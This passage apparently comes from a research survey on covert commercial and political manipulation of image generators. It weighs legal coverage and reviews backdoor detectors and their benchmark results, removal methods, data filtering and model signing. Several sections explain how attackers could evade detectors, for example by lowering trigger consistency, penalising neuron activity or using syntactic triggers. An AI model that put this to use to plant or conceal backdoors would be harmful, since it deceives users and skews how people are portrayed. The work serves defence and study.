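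Wu and Bao also point out that a generative advertisement could outlast its contract. Providers train their models on users' reactions to earlier outputs. If some of those outputs contained a sponsor's products and nobody kept track of which, the model may learn to favour the brand. Its weights would then contain a trigger-free bias that the provider never meant to keep and that no sponsor is still paying for.

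### The cases side by side

| | Labelled advertisement beside the picture | Unlabelled brand in the picture, sold by the provider | Brand planted by an outsider | Planted political slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorised it | Provider and advertiser | Provider and advertiser | Only the attacker and any paying client | The attacker, or the provider itself |
| Does the user know | Yes | No | No | No |
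| What the user loses | Some attention | Some control over the picture | Some control over the picture | Control over how the picture portrays people |
| Can anyone count the harm | Mostly | Partly, through clicks and sales | Partly, through clicks and sales | Hardly |
| Who could complain | Users and rival companies | The same people, if they find out | Also the provider, and the brand if it wasn't involved | Users and the people portrayed, if they find out |
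| How to find it | It is in plain view | Match the logo, or look for payments | Match the logo | Compare with a clean model, if one exists |

Authorisation protects the provider more than the user. From the user's side, the two middle columns look the same until somebody finds a contract.

Harm is easier to measure when images promote brands, because money is involved at every stage. DiffAuction produces a price for each placement, and a rival could estimate its lost sales. Researchers can count images altered to carry a political slant, but the harm depends on whether those images change anyone's opinion, and there is little evidence about that.

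A logo is easier to detect than a slant because a program can compare a suspected logo with a reference image, and no such image exists for a slant. But a match shows only that the logo is present. Proving that someone planted it still requires a comparison with a clean model, so the difference in detection is less clear-cut than it appears in the table.

Qiu and Mei define commercial influence by exactly this comparison:

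P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is the promoted product, u is the user's preferences, c is the context, π is a commercial intervention in the system, and ∅ is no intervention. The "do" means that someone has set the system up that way. If x is instead the bald president in a red tie, the formula gives the tampered model's bias rate minus the clean model's. The calculation works without a commercial interest, although the definition requires one.

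They then sort influence into four tiers, according to what the intervention changes:

| Tier | What changes | A possible example in image generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which product appears | A logo on a shirt |
| 2 | How the content frames a subject | Milk on every breakfast table, with no brand |
| 3 | What the user does next | A suggested link to a shop below the picture |
| 4 | What the user prefers over time | Hundreds of pictures in which one lifestyle looks attractive |

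Detection generally gets harder from tier 1 to tier 4, although Qiu and Mei say a branded object in an image may be harder to spot than slanted framing in text. Finding tier 2 influence requires comparing the output with a neutral baseline, and commercial framing looks much like a bias the model picked up on its own. Most of the evidence for tiers 2 to 4 shows only that such influence is possible, not that anyone sells it.

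Commercial and political manipulation can fall in the same tier. A party's flag in the background is tier 1 and as easy to match as a Nike logo. The president's baldness and the unbranded milk are both tier 2. Qiu and Mei suggest that industry associations would be natural buyers of tier 2 manipulation because they profit when people want the whole product category. An investigator would have as much trouble finding the milk producers' influence as the political attacker's. So a political slant is hard to detect mainly because of its framing rather than its political content.

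### Is political manipulation worse in kind?

Covert political manipulation may differ from commercial insertion partly because political decisions are collective. Someone who buys a burger because of a planted logo bears most of the consequences and can choose another one next time. If planted images tip an election, the result also binds people who never saw them.

Another difference is that providers can be open about commercial insertion but apparently not about political manipulation. A provider could tell users that its free pictures contain sponsors' products, and some would accept that. It is hard to imagine a provider announcing that it makes opposition politicians look ten years older at the government's request, because the slant works only on people who think the picture is the model's ordinary output.

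This second argument is weaker than it looks. Political messages can be sold openly as labelled advertisements, and nothing technical prevents a provider from showing one while a picture is loading. Secretly altering the user's own picture is dishonest whether it promotes a political message or a brand. BrandFusion is valuable to advertisers partly because the products it inserts look as if they belong in the scene, and a label would take away some of that advantage.

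The opposing view is that both practices are wrong because they are secret. Users believe that a picture reflects their request and the model's general habits, when a third party has made some of the choices. On this view, showing a logo and steering a preference differ only by degree. The tiers support this, because there is no obvious break between a branded cup, an unbranded glass of milk and a flattering portrait of a minister. Vice and colleagues seem to share this view, since they remark that their burger scenario becomes more sinister with different parties. Wu and Bao likewise warn that a system built to sell visibility could also promote a political agenda.

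Secrecy is not all that matters, because a disclosed slant can still do harm. A provider whose terms of service said that it portrays the government favourably would be honest, but if most of a country used it, the effect on public debate could still be serious. Undisclosed brands also differ greatly in how much harm they could do. An unlabelled soft drink in a picture of a picnic matters less than an unlabelled food supplement in a picture for a health leaflet, which could do more harm than many political slants.

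Covert political manipulation and covert commercial insertion are probably wrong for the same reason, their secrecy, but the political case is usually much more serious because its stakes are collective. The difference matters for regulation, because a rule against hidden sponsorship would cover much of both cases but miss a provider that slants its images without being paid.

### Which laws would apply?

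Existing law mostly treats commercial and political messages separately. In the EU, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids businesses to hide the commercial purpose of what they do when this is likely to affect consumers' purchases. The E-Commerce Directive of 2000 requires online services to clearly identify commercial communications and the businesses behind them, whether or not anyone buys anything. A provider paid to secretly put a coffee chain's cups into users' pictures would probably break both. Neither applies to a political party's message, since both concern the promotion of goods, services or businesses.

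The Digital Services Act of 2022 defines advertising more widely, to include non-commercial messages. Online platforms must label each advertisement and name whoever paid for it. But the rule covers services that publish users' content, such as a model-sharing site, and may not cover a generator that returns a picture only to the person who asked for it. The act also counts something as an advertisement only if the platform itself was paid, which rules out a logo that an uploader has hidden in a LoRA. Small companies are exempt. Qiu and Mei consider it unclear whether the act, or the corresponding US guidelines, would extend to influence that builds up over many interactions.

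The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive commercial practices. Its 2015 policy statement on deceptively formatted advertisements treats an advertisement as deceptive if people can't tell that it is one and this matters to their choices. However, in 2005 the FTC declined a request from the campaign group Commercial Alert to require labels for product placement on television, because a product that merely appears on screen usually comes with no factual claim that could mislead viewers. A cup in a generated picture comes with no such claim either. But television viewers know that a producer chose the props, whereas people who write a prompt have reason to think they chose what is in the picture. The FTC could therefore reach a different conclusion about image generators.

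US consumers who were deceived can't sue under the FTC Act, so they depend on the commission or on state laws. Since a 2019 reform, EU countries must give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to remedies such as compensation.

For political messages, the main EU law is Regulation 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, most of which has applied since October 2025. It covers messages published on behalf of political actors, and messages that are both likely and designed to influence an election, a referendum or the making of a law. These messages are normally paid for, but the definition also includes in-house campaigns. Each advertisement must carry a label that identifies it as political and names the sponsor, and a notice with details such as the amount paid. In the three months before an election, companies may not sell related advertising services to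 most sponsors from outside the EU. Fines can reach 6% of a company's annual turnover.

The regulation fits a party that pays a provider to add its symbol to pictures. It fits a subtle slant less well, because someone would have to show that a politician's apparent age in a generated picture is a "message" and that its purpose was to influence a vote, and the picture alone doesn't show either. The regulation also exempts political opinions that people express in a personal capacity, so it wouldn't apply to a user who unknowingly shares a slanted picture.

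US federal election law is narrower. Political committees must put a "paid for by" notice on their public advertising, which since 2023 has clearly included paid placements on other people's websites and apps. Other sponsors need one mainly when they openly urge people to vote for or against a candidate or ask for donations, and an image of a frail-looking president does neither.

| Case | EU | US |
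|---|---|---|
| A provider hides a paid brand in users' pictures | Consumer law applies | The FTC could act, but the 2005 decision is an obstacle |
| A company pays someone to hide its brand in a shared LoRA | Consumer law applies to the company, but the sharing site's advertising duties don't | The same as above |
| A party pays a provider to slant pictures | The political advertising regulation probably applies | Election law probably applies if a party committee pays |
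| A foreign government plants a slant through a shared model | The regulation might apply, but its duties fall mainly on companies that sell or publish advertising | Election law probably doesn't apply unless the pictures openly urge a vote |
| A provider slants pictures for its own reasons | The regulation applies only if the aim is to influence a vote or a law | Election law probably doesn't apply |

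Consumer law can also be used against a provider that slants its own images, because the generator is itself a product. A company that advertises its generator as neutral while secretly steering how it portrays politicians may be misleading its customers, which could be an unfair practice in the EU and a deceptive one in the US. A provider that never claimed to be neutral would be much harder to hold liable, and in the US it would probably argue that the slant is protected speech.

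## Can tampering be detected or removed?

Laws against hidden manipulation help only if someone can detect it. Since 2024, researchers have built several detectors for backdoors in image generators, most of which check prompts rather than models. The prompt detectors are designed for a company that runs a model downloaded from an unknown source and doesn't know whether it contains a backdoor or what would trigger it. The company runs the detector on every incoming prompt and refuses the suspicious ones. It doesn't have to guess the trigger, because any prompt that activates the backdoor contains it.

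### Signs of a triggered prompt

Cross-attention produces a map for each word in a prompt, showing how strongly that word acts on each region of the picture. The maps for "dog" and "beach" normally differ. In 2024 Zhongqi Wang and colleagues noticed that a trigger tends to take over the other words' maps, making them all alike. Their detector, T2IShield, measures this similarity. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of the detector, one that computes a single number for how far the maps have contracted and one that compares the correlations between them.

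UFID, a detection method by Zihan Guan and colleagues, needs only the finished pictures. It makes slightly altered copies of a prompt, generates a picture from each and measures how similar the pictures are. If a backdoor returns one fixed picture whatever else the prompt contains, the similarity is unusually high. *BlackMirror* reports an average similarity of 0.94 for triggered prompts in a model with the VillanDiffusion backdoor and 0.82 for harmless ones. Similarity separates the two less well when a backdoor only turns dogs into cats, because the rest of the picture can still vary. For BadT2I, the averages were 0.757 for triggered prompts and 0.748 for harmless ones.

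T2IShield has a similar weakness. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, argue that both detectors assume the trigger determines the whole picture. Their own detector, NaviT2I, tests the words individually. It replaces one word at a time with a blank, skipping words such as "the", and records how much the activity of the denoiser's neurons changes. For the k-th word it computes

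Vₖ = δ(c, cₖ) / ‖τ(c) − τ(cₖ)‖

where c is the prompt, cₖ is the prompt with word k blanked out, δ is the change in neuron activity added up over the layers, and τ is the text encoder's output. The division corrects for the fact that some words carry more meaning than others. The prompt's score is the largest V divided by the average of the others, leaving out the top quarter. If six words have the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 4.0, the average of the lowest four is 1.0 and the score is 4. A prompt without such an outlier scores a little over 1.

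NaviT2I makes this comparison only at the first denoising step. In tests that switched prompts partway through generation, the image followed the earlier prompt even when the later one ran for more steps. Because NaviT2I checks a single step, a typical caption needs only about seven passes through the denoiser. This took 1.2 seconds, compared with 7.4 for T2IShield and 33 for UFID.

BlackMirror, like UFID, works from pictures alone. A language model lists the objects in the prompt, and a vision model describes the picture five times. BlackMirror then compares the prompt's objects with those that appear in at least three descriptions. An unrequested zebra or a missing cat is suspicious. But image generators often add objects, such as a tree behind a dog, so BlackMirror also checks whether the discrepancy persists. It deletes some of the correctly drawn objects from the prompt, generates five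 new pictures, and uses the vision model to check each one for the zebra. A harmless tree usually disappears from some of them. Without this check, BlackMirror wrongly flagged 93.1% of harmless prompts.

Li, Li and colleagues probe the model more actively. Their detector, SET, multiplies the attention scores by a factor λ before the softmax turns them into weights:

softmax(λ · QKᵀ / √d) · V

Suppose a region gives one word a score of 1 and another a score of 0. The weights are normally 73% and 27%. Multiplying the scores by λ = 0.2 changes the weights to 55% and 45%, while λ = 7 gives the first word more than 99.9%. SET measures how far the cross-attention output moves under several such factors. The response to triggered prompts differs from the response to harmless ones, although the direction of the difference depends on the attack. SET therefore learns the normal response from 1,000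 harmless prompts and flags prompts whose response is too far from it.

STEDF, a detector by Pan, Chen and colleagues, combines differences between denoising steps with traces that planting a backdoor leaves in the weights. They report detection rates of up to 99.8%.

In September 2026, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, introduced NDDL, which starts from normal behaviour rather than from any particular symptom. At every denoising step t it condenses the model's state into a list of statistics, rₜ, such as how concentrated the attention is and how much the estimated noise varies. A small network learns, from harmless prompts only, to predict the next list from the current one. The anomaly at each step is the prediction error

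Eₜ = (1/d) · ‖rₜ₊₁ − r̂ₜ₊₁‖²

where r̂ₜ₊₁ is the prediction and d is the length of the list. NDDL averages the error over short runs of steps and uses the highest average as the prompt's score. The combination of statistics matters a great deal. With statistics on the attention alone, accuracy against BadT2I was 63.5%, and with those on the noise alone it was 58.7%, but with attention, noise and the unfinished image together it was 99%.

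### How the detectors compare

*BlackMirror* compares four of these detectors on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using eight combinations of attack and target, with triggers in half of the prompts. Recall is the share of triggered prompts that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that contain a trigger. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Detector | What it needs | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
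|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | The model's internals | 43.2% | 45.3% | 47.3% |
| UFID | Only pictures | 79.6% | 48.8% | 72.3% |
| NaviT2I | The model's internals | 84.8% | 9.3% | 87.1% |
| BlackMirror | Only pictures | 95.4% | 15.1% | 89.5% |

BlackMirror has the best F1 of the four, but NaviT2I raises fewer false alarms. The text of *BlackMirror* reports a false positive rate below 5% for two object-replacement attacks, BadT2I and EvilEdit, but its table gives 14.3% and 10.3%, which seem the better figures to use. With a second set of targets, BlackMirror's F1 was 88.5% and its false positive rate was 11.0%, but it caught only 52% of the prompts that turned a motorbike into a bicycle.

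These percentages also rest on few prompts. The team generated 200 for each target, but the reported rates fit tests of only 50 prompts, since 10.3% is 3 in 29 and VillanDiffusion's 28.1% is 9 in 32. If so, the average false positive rate comes from 33 mistakes on about 216 harmless prompts, and the true rate could easily be between 10% and 20%.

Li, Liu and colleagues used 1,000 harmless and 1,000 triggered prompts per attack, drawn from a collection of real users' prompts. The table gives the share of prompts that each detector classified correctly on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

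| Detector | BadT2I | EvilEdit | MasqLoRA | Rickrolling | STEBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | 71.5% | 62.5% | 68.1% | 62.0% | 52.7% |
| T2IShield | 84.8% | 85.3% | 81.3% | 85.5% | 73.3% |
| NaviT2I | 96.3% | 94.8% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 79.8% |
| STEDF | 99.3% | 98.0% | 97.5% | 96.2% | 89.3% |
| NDDL | 99.0% | 98.5% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 96.8% |

STEDF does worst on STEBA, the fast attack that Pan, Chen and colleagues published with it, probably because STEBA changes little of the network and so leaves fainter traces. On SDXL, the gap between the two best detectors was wider, with 83.3% for STEDF and 97.2% for NDDL.

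NDDL appears to have a clear lead, but the older detectors do far better in this comparison than elsewhere. EvilEdit is the best example because all the groups used the same trigger phrase, "beautiful cat".

| Accuracy on EvilEdit | Zhai, Li and colleagues | Li, Li and colleagues | Li, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | 47.2% | 51.8% | 62.5% |
| T2IShield (better version) | 50.8% | 49.7% | 85.3% |
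| NaviT2I | 71.7% | 61.2% | 94.8% |

The difference is more likely to come from the prompts than from the version of Stable Diffusion. Li, Liu and colleagues used version 1.5 and the other two groups mainly used 1.4, but Zhai (2025), in the supplement to the NaviT2I paper, gives 70.9% for NaviT2I on 1.5. The other two groups also used short photo captions as prompts. A detector that scored 95% in one test scored between 61% and 72% in the others. Nobody outside the team that built NDDL has yet published a test of it, so its figures could fall just as far.

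### Newer generators

T2IShield can't run on Stable Diffusion 3.5 because it needs the attention maps of the older U-Net design. UFID runs on that model but does no better than guessing. Zhai, Li and colleagues found that NaviT2I classified 88.7% of prompts correctly when a Rickrolling trigger replaced the whole picture and 74.3% when it only changed the style.

Li, Liu and colleagues report 91.2% for NDDL on Stable Diffusion 3.5, compared with 83.8% for NaviT2I and 42.2% for UFID. On PixArt-α, which also uses a transformer as its denoiser, the figures were 92.3%, 85.5% and 52.5%. NDDL scored highest on both models, but it made about five times as many mistakes on them as on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

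On Stable Diffusion 3.5, both groups used only Rickrolling, which alters the text encoder but not the transformer. These results therefore provide little evidence about backdoors in a transformer's weights. None of the detector papers includes a test on FLUX.

### When triggers are rare

Half of the prompts in these tests contained a trigger, but in real use almost none would, so a much larger share of alarms would be false. Suppose a service receives 100,000 prompts, of which 100 contain a trigger. With a recall of 95.4%, BlackMirror would catch about 95 of them. With a false positive rate of 15.1%, it would also flag about 15,000 of the 99,900 harmless prompts. Only about one alarm in 160 would be real, and the F1 would fall from 89.5% in the tests to about 1.2%.

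NaviT2I would do only slightly better, with 85 real alarms and about 9,300 false ones. Its false positive rate results from the team's choice of threshold, 1.2 standard deviations above the average score of harmless prompts. If those scores follow a bell curve, 11.5% of them lie above the threshold. Cutting the rate to one in a thousand would require a threshold of about 3.1 standard deviations, and NaviT2I would then miss many more triggers. Raising the threshold from 1.2 to 1.5 already cut accuracy on EvilEdit from 71.7% to 66.8%.

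Li, Liu and colleagues give no false positive rate for NDDL, but its average accuracy over the five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5 was 98.1%. If it is equally accurate on harmless and triggered prompts, its false positive rate is about 1.9%. Given 100,000 harmless prompts and 100 triggered ones, it would raise roughly 1,900 false alarms and catch 98 triggered prompts. That would be a big improvement, but about 19 of every 20 refused prompts would still be harmless.

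Checking every prompt also takes time. BlackMirror needs about 25 seconds per prompt on two consumer graphics cards, or about a month for 100,000 prompts. NaviT2I would take about a day and a half for the same number on one card.

False alarms matter less if the company only wants to know whether the model has a backdoor. It could record the alarms and look for words that keep turning up. BlackMirror normally flags about 15 in 100 prompts, so an odd word would stand out if BlackMirror flagged 95 of the 100 prompts containing it. This wouldn't work for a secret key that its owner uses only twice, or for a trigger that is a sentence structure rather than a word.

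### What the tests leave out

None of the published tests of these detectors includes the most politically useful kind of backdoor, the one by Naseh and colleagues that gives a president a bald head and a red tie. BlackMirror would probably miss it. BlackMirror deletes correctly drawn objects from the prompt on the assumption that they are unrelated to the trigger, but here the president is both correctly drawn and half of the trigger. Deleting the word would switch the backdoor off, so the bald head and red tie would disappear from the new pictures, as harmless details do.

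The other reason is that the look doesn't appear every time. BlackMirror flags an object only if its average confidence that the object is present in the five new pictures is above 99.9%, so in practice all five must show it. Naseh and colleagues' backdoor produced its chosen look in 64.6% of pictures, so the chance of five in a row is 0.646⁵, or about 11%. An attacker can defeat a test for persistence by deliberately keeping the rate well below 100%.

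NDDL might do better because it doesn't depend on what the picture shows. Li, Liu and colleagues prove that a harmless prompt's prediction error is at most η, the network's largest error on normal behaviour, while a triggered prompt's error is at least ‖δ‖ − η, where δ is what the backdoor adds to the step. These bounds guarantee a gap between the two errors only if ‖δ‖ is more than 2η. A backdoor that turns a dog into a cat may well meet that condition, but nobody has measured whether one that changes the colour of a tie does.

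Researchers have tested two-word triggers, but only phrases such as "beautiful cat" and "cool car", in which the words are adjacent and the generated image contradicts the prompt. Zhai, Li and colleagues expected their method, NaviT2I, to work well on two-word triggers, because blanking out either word disables the backdoor. In their supplement, however, it does worse on "beautiful cat" than on any other trigger. EvilEdit changes only the cross-attention matrices, and in their measurements its trigger stood out less from ordinary words than those of Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion. The combination of "president" and "writing", which can appear anywhere in a sentence, remains untested.

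NaviT2I, SET and NDDL all learn what is normal by running harmless prompts through the model they are checking. If that model has been manipulated without a trigger, as in Silent Branding, and adds a logo to pictures regardless of the prompt, the detectors learn the logo as normal. They could avoid this by learning from a clean version of the same model, if the user had one.

BlackMirror doesn't learn from the suspect model, but it has other difficulties with logos. It checks for inserted patches by prompting the image model to say whether any region looks pasted in, and Jang and colleagues designed Silent Branding to avoid that look. If BlackMirror listed the logo as an unrequested object, the test for persistence would apply. Even when every training picture was poisoned, the logo appeared in only 45% of images, and at that rate the chance of it appearing in five images in a row is under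 2%. Matching pictures against a list of known logos would be more promising, at least for brands on the list.

### Disturbing the prompt

An operator who can't tell which prompts contain a trigger can slightly alter every prompt in the hope of disrupting the trigger. *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tests this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a program that replaces lookalike foreign letters with ordinary ones, replaces some words with synonyms or translations, and then deletes, swaps or inserts a few letters at random. "Beautiful car" might become "beautful car", and "white cat" "white gato".

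| Attack | Trigger | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | A lookalike letter (two versions) | 100% | 0% |
| Personalisation | A made-up word | 100% | 0% |
| Personalisation | A two-word phrase | 100% | 0% |
| VillanDiffusion | A two-word phrase | 99% | 28% |
| VillanDiffusion | A made-up word | 100% | 30% |

Chew and colleagues explain this through the text encoder. Rickrolling and personalisation move the trigger's vector to the target but leave nearby vectors where they were. These include the vectors of misspelled triggers, so the misspellings keep their old meaning. VillanDiffusion doesn't change the encoder, so a misspelled trigger's vector stays close to the original trigger's. The tampered denoiser probably reacts to some of these nearby vectors too, which would explain the remaining 28% to 30%.

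By the same reasoning, the defence should fail against SemBD. Its trigger survives paraphrasing, which changes the prompt much more than a typing error does. Altering the prompt also does not help if the manipulation has no trigger.

A drawback of this defense is that it changes every user's prompt. Chew and colleagues tested the effect on 3,000 harmless captions and found that FID improved, for example from 41.4 to 31.3 with the Rickrolling model. But FID doesn't compare pictures with their prompts, so it doesn't measure how often "white gato" still produces a white cat.

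### Taking the backdoor out of the model

Removing a backdoor is much easier if somebody knows the trigger. Both NaviT2I and NDDL can identify the suspicious words in a prompt they have flagged. NDDL replaces each word in turn with several unimportant ones, such as "the" or "of", and checks how far the anomaly score falls. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it identified the complete trigger in the following shares of triggered prompts.

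| Kind of trigger | T2IShield | NaviT2I | NDDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 86.8% | 96.8% | 98.8% |
| Several words | 81.3% | 96.8% | 98.5% |
| Special character | 89.2% | 93.3% | 96.0% |
| Whole sentence | 73.8% | 81.5% | 89.2% |

On Stable Diffusion 3.5, NDDL found the complete trigger in 87.5% of cases, compared with 75.5% for NaviT2I.

Once NDDL has found the trigger phrase, the owner can in principle edit it out with the same algebra that EvilEdit uses to plant a backdoor. The owner treats that phrase as the trigger and a harmless phrase as the target, so that "beautiful cat" gets the keys and values of plain "cat". The edit would also shift words with similar vectors, as EvilEdit's does, and it wouldn't undo any damage the attack had done to other prompts.

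Of the four defences in Lin and colleagues' benchmark, only T2IShield removes a text trigger from a model. Chew and colleagues' method leaves the model unchanged, while TERD and Elijah deal with backdoors triggered by a pattern in the starting noise. Li, Li and colleagues mention other ways to repair a model, such as making it unlearn the trigger or training a copy to imitate its good behaviour. They warn that such repairs can reduce image quality and that the number of possible triggers makes the right one hard to find.

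*Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, 2026) reports the best removal result so far. Its method, which relies on how consistent the noise estimates are over time, made an average of 98.5% of triggered samples harmless, with a mild loss of image quality. It also improved average detection accuracy by 11%. If the 98.5% figure holds up more widely, the method would solve most of the problem for backdoors with a trigger.

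Further training on clean pictures is simpler but works badly. The BadT2I and SemBD backdoors largely survived it, and the bias that Naseh and colleagues implanted weakened without disappearing. Clean captions don't contain the trigger, so the training loss never penalises the model's response to it, and the backdoor weakens only as a side effect of other changes.

Retraining did remove BadT2I's backdoor when the captions of the clean pictures contained the trigger, which a user normally doesn't know. NDDL could supply it, since it finds the complete trigger in nine cases out of ten. Nobody seems to have tested the two steps together, but a service that collected triggers with NDDL and then retrained on clean pictures with those triggers in their captions would have a good chance of cleaning its model. Somebody would first have to use the backdoor, though, and that might never happen if the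 trigger is a secret key.

### Filtering the training data

Developers who train their own models can try to filter out poisoned data, usually by discarding images with low CLIP similarity to their captions. This should catch crude mislabelling. But in most attacks that rely on mismatched image-caption pairs, including BadT2I and the personalisation attacks, the attacker trains the model and has no reason to filter.

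Attackers whose images must pass someone else's filter use captions that match the images. LAION's threshold for image-caption similarity removed only about 22% of Naseh and colleagues' pairs, so an attacker could make up the loss by producing about 28% more, at little cost. The small logos that Silent Branding adds hardly change how well an image matches its caption.

Recaptioning the pictures in detail might help more than discarding some of them. Naseh and colleagues deliberately leave the bald head and the tie out of their captions. If the captions mentioned these details, the model would be less likely to associate them with presidents who write, and the same goes for a logo. This is a prediction from how the training works, and it depends on the captioning model noticing the detail and describing it correctly, which the attack by Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues is designed to prevent.

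Filters such as LightShed do much better against known tools, but if an attacker writes a new tool and doesn't publish it, defenders have no examples to train the filters on.

### Attackers who know about the detector

The detectors above were mostly tested on attacks that weren't designed to evade them. Zhai, Li and colleagues tried to evade NaviT2I by using a whole sentence as the trigger, which spreads its effect over many words so that each one stands out less. This lowered the detector's AUROC from 97.0% for a one-word trigger to 89.7%. AUROC is the chance that a random triggered prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one, and 50% is guessing. The sentence backdoor also went off by mistake on 7% of harmless prompts, which could reveal it.

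They then trained a backdoor with an extra penalty for changing the neurons' activity, which is the signal NaviT2I measures. With a weak penalty, the backdoor worked every time and the AUROC was 93.6%. A penalty ten times stronger lowered the AUROC to 81.2%, but the backdoor then worked only 42% of the time, and 13% of harmless prompts also triggered it. With a penalty a thousand times stronger than that, image quality fell sharply, with the FID rising from 13.0 to 64.7. In this test, at least, an attacker couldn't hide the signal without making the backdoor unreliable or degrading the images.

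Their attempt to use a writing style as the trigger, with prompts in the manner of the Bible, failed for a similar reason. It succeeded 28.5% of the time and was also triggered by 16.3% of harmless prompts. They had planted this backdoor in the denoiser, and suggested that cross-attention is too simple to pick up a feature like style. IBA, an attack by Jie Zhang and colleagues, instead plants its backdoor in the text encoder and uses sentence structure as the trigger. When Li, Li and colleagues tested the detectors on it, NaviT2I's AUROC was 54.9%, barely better than guessing. UFID's was 13.7%, meaning it usually rated the triggered prompts as safer than the harmless ones.

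SET did much better on IBA, with an AUROC of 92.9%, and had the highest average AUROC over the five attacks compared, at 95.1%. But it classified only 64.9% of the IBA prompts correctly. SET usually scored triggered prompts higher than clean ones, which is what AUROC measures, but it set the cutoff for flagging a prompt in the wrong place, which lowered its accuracy.

SET also depends heavily on its settings. Its average AUROC was 95.1% when it learned from 1,000 harmless prompts, but 61.8% with 800 and 44.5% with 1,200. Measuring the first five denoising steps gave 95.1%, compared with 42.0% for the first three and 68.3% for the first seven. A sound method shouldn't get this much worse after learning from 200 more harmless prompts. Li, Li and colleagues could find settings that worked because they had triggered prompts to test them on. A company checking a downloaded model has no such prompts,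 so it can't tell which settings would suit a backdoor the model might contain.

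## What governance safeguards have been proposed?

Most proposed safeguards are meant to establish who published a model and what went into it, show viewers which images are AI-generated, or hold someone accountable for tampering, and don't involve testing the model for backdoors. Few of their drafters had image generators in mind, so their effect on the attacks described above is partly inferred.

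### Signing model files

A digital signature lets users check that a model is the one its publisher released. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for this from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model, including the weights and the tokenizer, and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. The user's software computes the hashes again and checks the signature with a matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed even one weight since signing.

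Signing would stop an attacker who breaks into a hosting site or a company's storage and alters a model that people already trust. EvilEdit would suit that attack because it takes only a second to run. Signing also exposes impostors. In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the group's AI work, said that several accounts on Hugging Face offer Llama, Meta's language model, but only one of them is Meta's. The others belong to security researchers who want to show that a familiar name doesn't prove who published a model.

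Signing works only if publishers sign their models and users, or their software, check the signatures. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all its own models in its catalogue since March 2025. Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models, creates a signature automatically when somebody uploads a model. In July 2026, Maruseac still hoped that programs such as PyTorch, which many AI models run on, would start refusing models whose signatures don't match. Maruseac did not name Civitai or Liblib among the adopters.

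An attacker who uploads a poisoned LoRA can sign it like anyone else, so a valid signature doesn't prove that a file is clean. Software signing has existed for decades, and criminals still obtain valid signatures. According to Xakep's *Microsoft конфисковала домен сервиса, который использовался для подписи вредоносного ПО* (2026), Microsoft shut down a service that signed malware for customers who paid $5,000 to $9,000. Its operators had created more than 1,000 certificates, probably using stolen identities, and Windows accepted a malicious imitation of Microsoft Teams as legitimate.

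Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior" and to record any unsigned model as an open risk. This is sensible for a company that can restrict itself to a few known suppliers, but it gives little help to someone choosing among hobbyists' LoRAs, whose makers are strangers even if they sign their models.

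### Recording what went into a model

ralphbean, in *OMS model signature and other attestations*, distinguishes a signature from a provenance statement, which describes how somebody built the model, and from a bill of materials, which lists its components, such as the base model and the training datasets. Two common formats for such lists, CycloneDX and SPDX, record a model's ancestry without any cryptographic check, as Sharif notes in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force. An uploader can therefore write whatever they like.

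OpenSSF plans to combine these records in a second version of its format, so one signed file could record, for example, that one model is a compressed copy of another. The group also wants to sign datasets, which would help against attackers who replace images after a dataset's release, as in the expired-domain attack.

Such records would be most useful for merged models. If somebody merges five LoRAs and records the hash of each, and researchers later find a backdoor in one of them, a program could identify every merged model whose record lists that LoRA, including copies on other sites. Maruseac describes a similar search for models trained on an outdated dataset. However, hobbyists have little reason to fill in such a list, and attackers have good reason to leave things out. Sites such as Civitai that train LoRAs on their own computers could record the inputs automatically.

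A trustworthy record of a model's base also lets users compare the two sets of weights directly. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft advises comparing every model with its declared base before using it and after every update. Legitimate fine-tuning tends to change the weights broadly, while a planted backdoor may change a few weights a lot.

EvilEdit's formula suggests that this comparison could reveal more than the presence of tampering. With a single-vector trigger, subtracting the original matrix from the edited one leaves

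W* − W = W(target − trigger)triggerᵀ / (λ + ‖trigger‖²)

Every row of this difference is a multiple of the trigger's vector. In the two-dimensional example, the trigger is (1, 0) and the rows are (−0.91, 0) and (0.91, 0). A defender who had the original weights could find that direction and look for words whose vectors point the same way. This is a prediction from the algebra, not a test result. Real triggers are often phrases with several vectors, and any later fine-tuning would make the pattern less clear.

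Comparing weights with the base model works poorly for LoRAs. A LoRA file is, by design, a low-rank difference from the base model, so finding such a difference is not suspicious. The defender would need a clean version of the same LoRA for comparison.

### Scanning by the sharing sites

According to ITPro, Microsoft's researchers also recommend scanning every uploaded model for unusual neurons, weights or behaviour, and warning users that third-party models can be unsafe. The warning would take almost no effort to add. The scanning is harder to judge because Microsoft suggested that AI agents do it but, as Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam points out, gave no detection rates, false positive rates or costs.

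In February 2026, Microsoft presented a backdoor scanner for GPT-style language models. The Hacker News explains that the scanner works because poisoned models tend to reproduce their poisoned training examples, including the trigger. It works best on backdoors that always give the same output. No model-sharing site seems to have an equivalent for image models.

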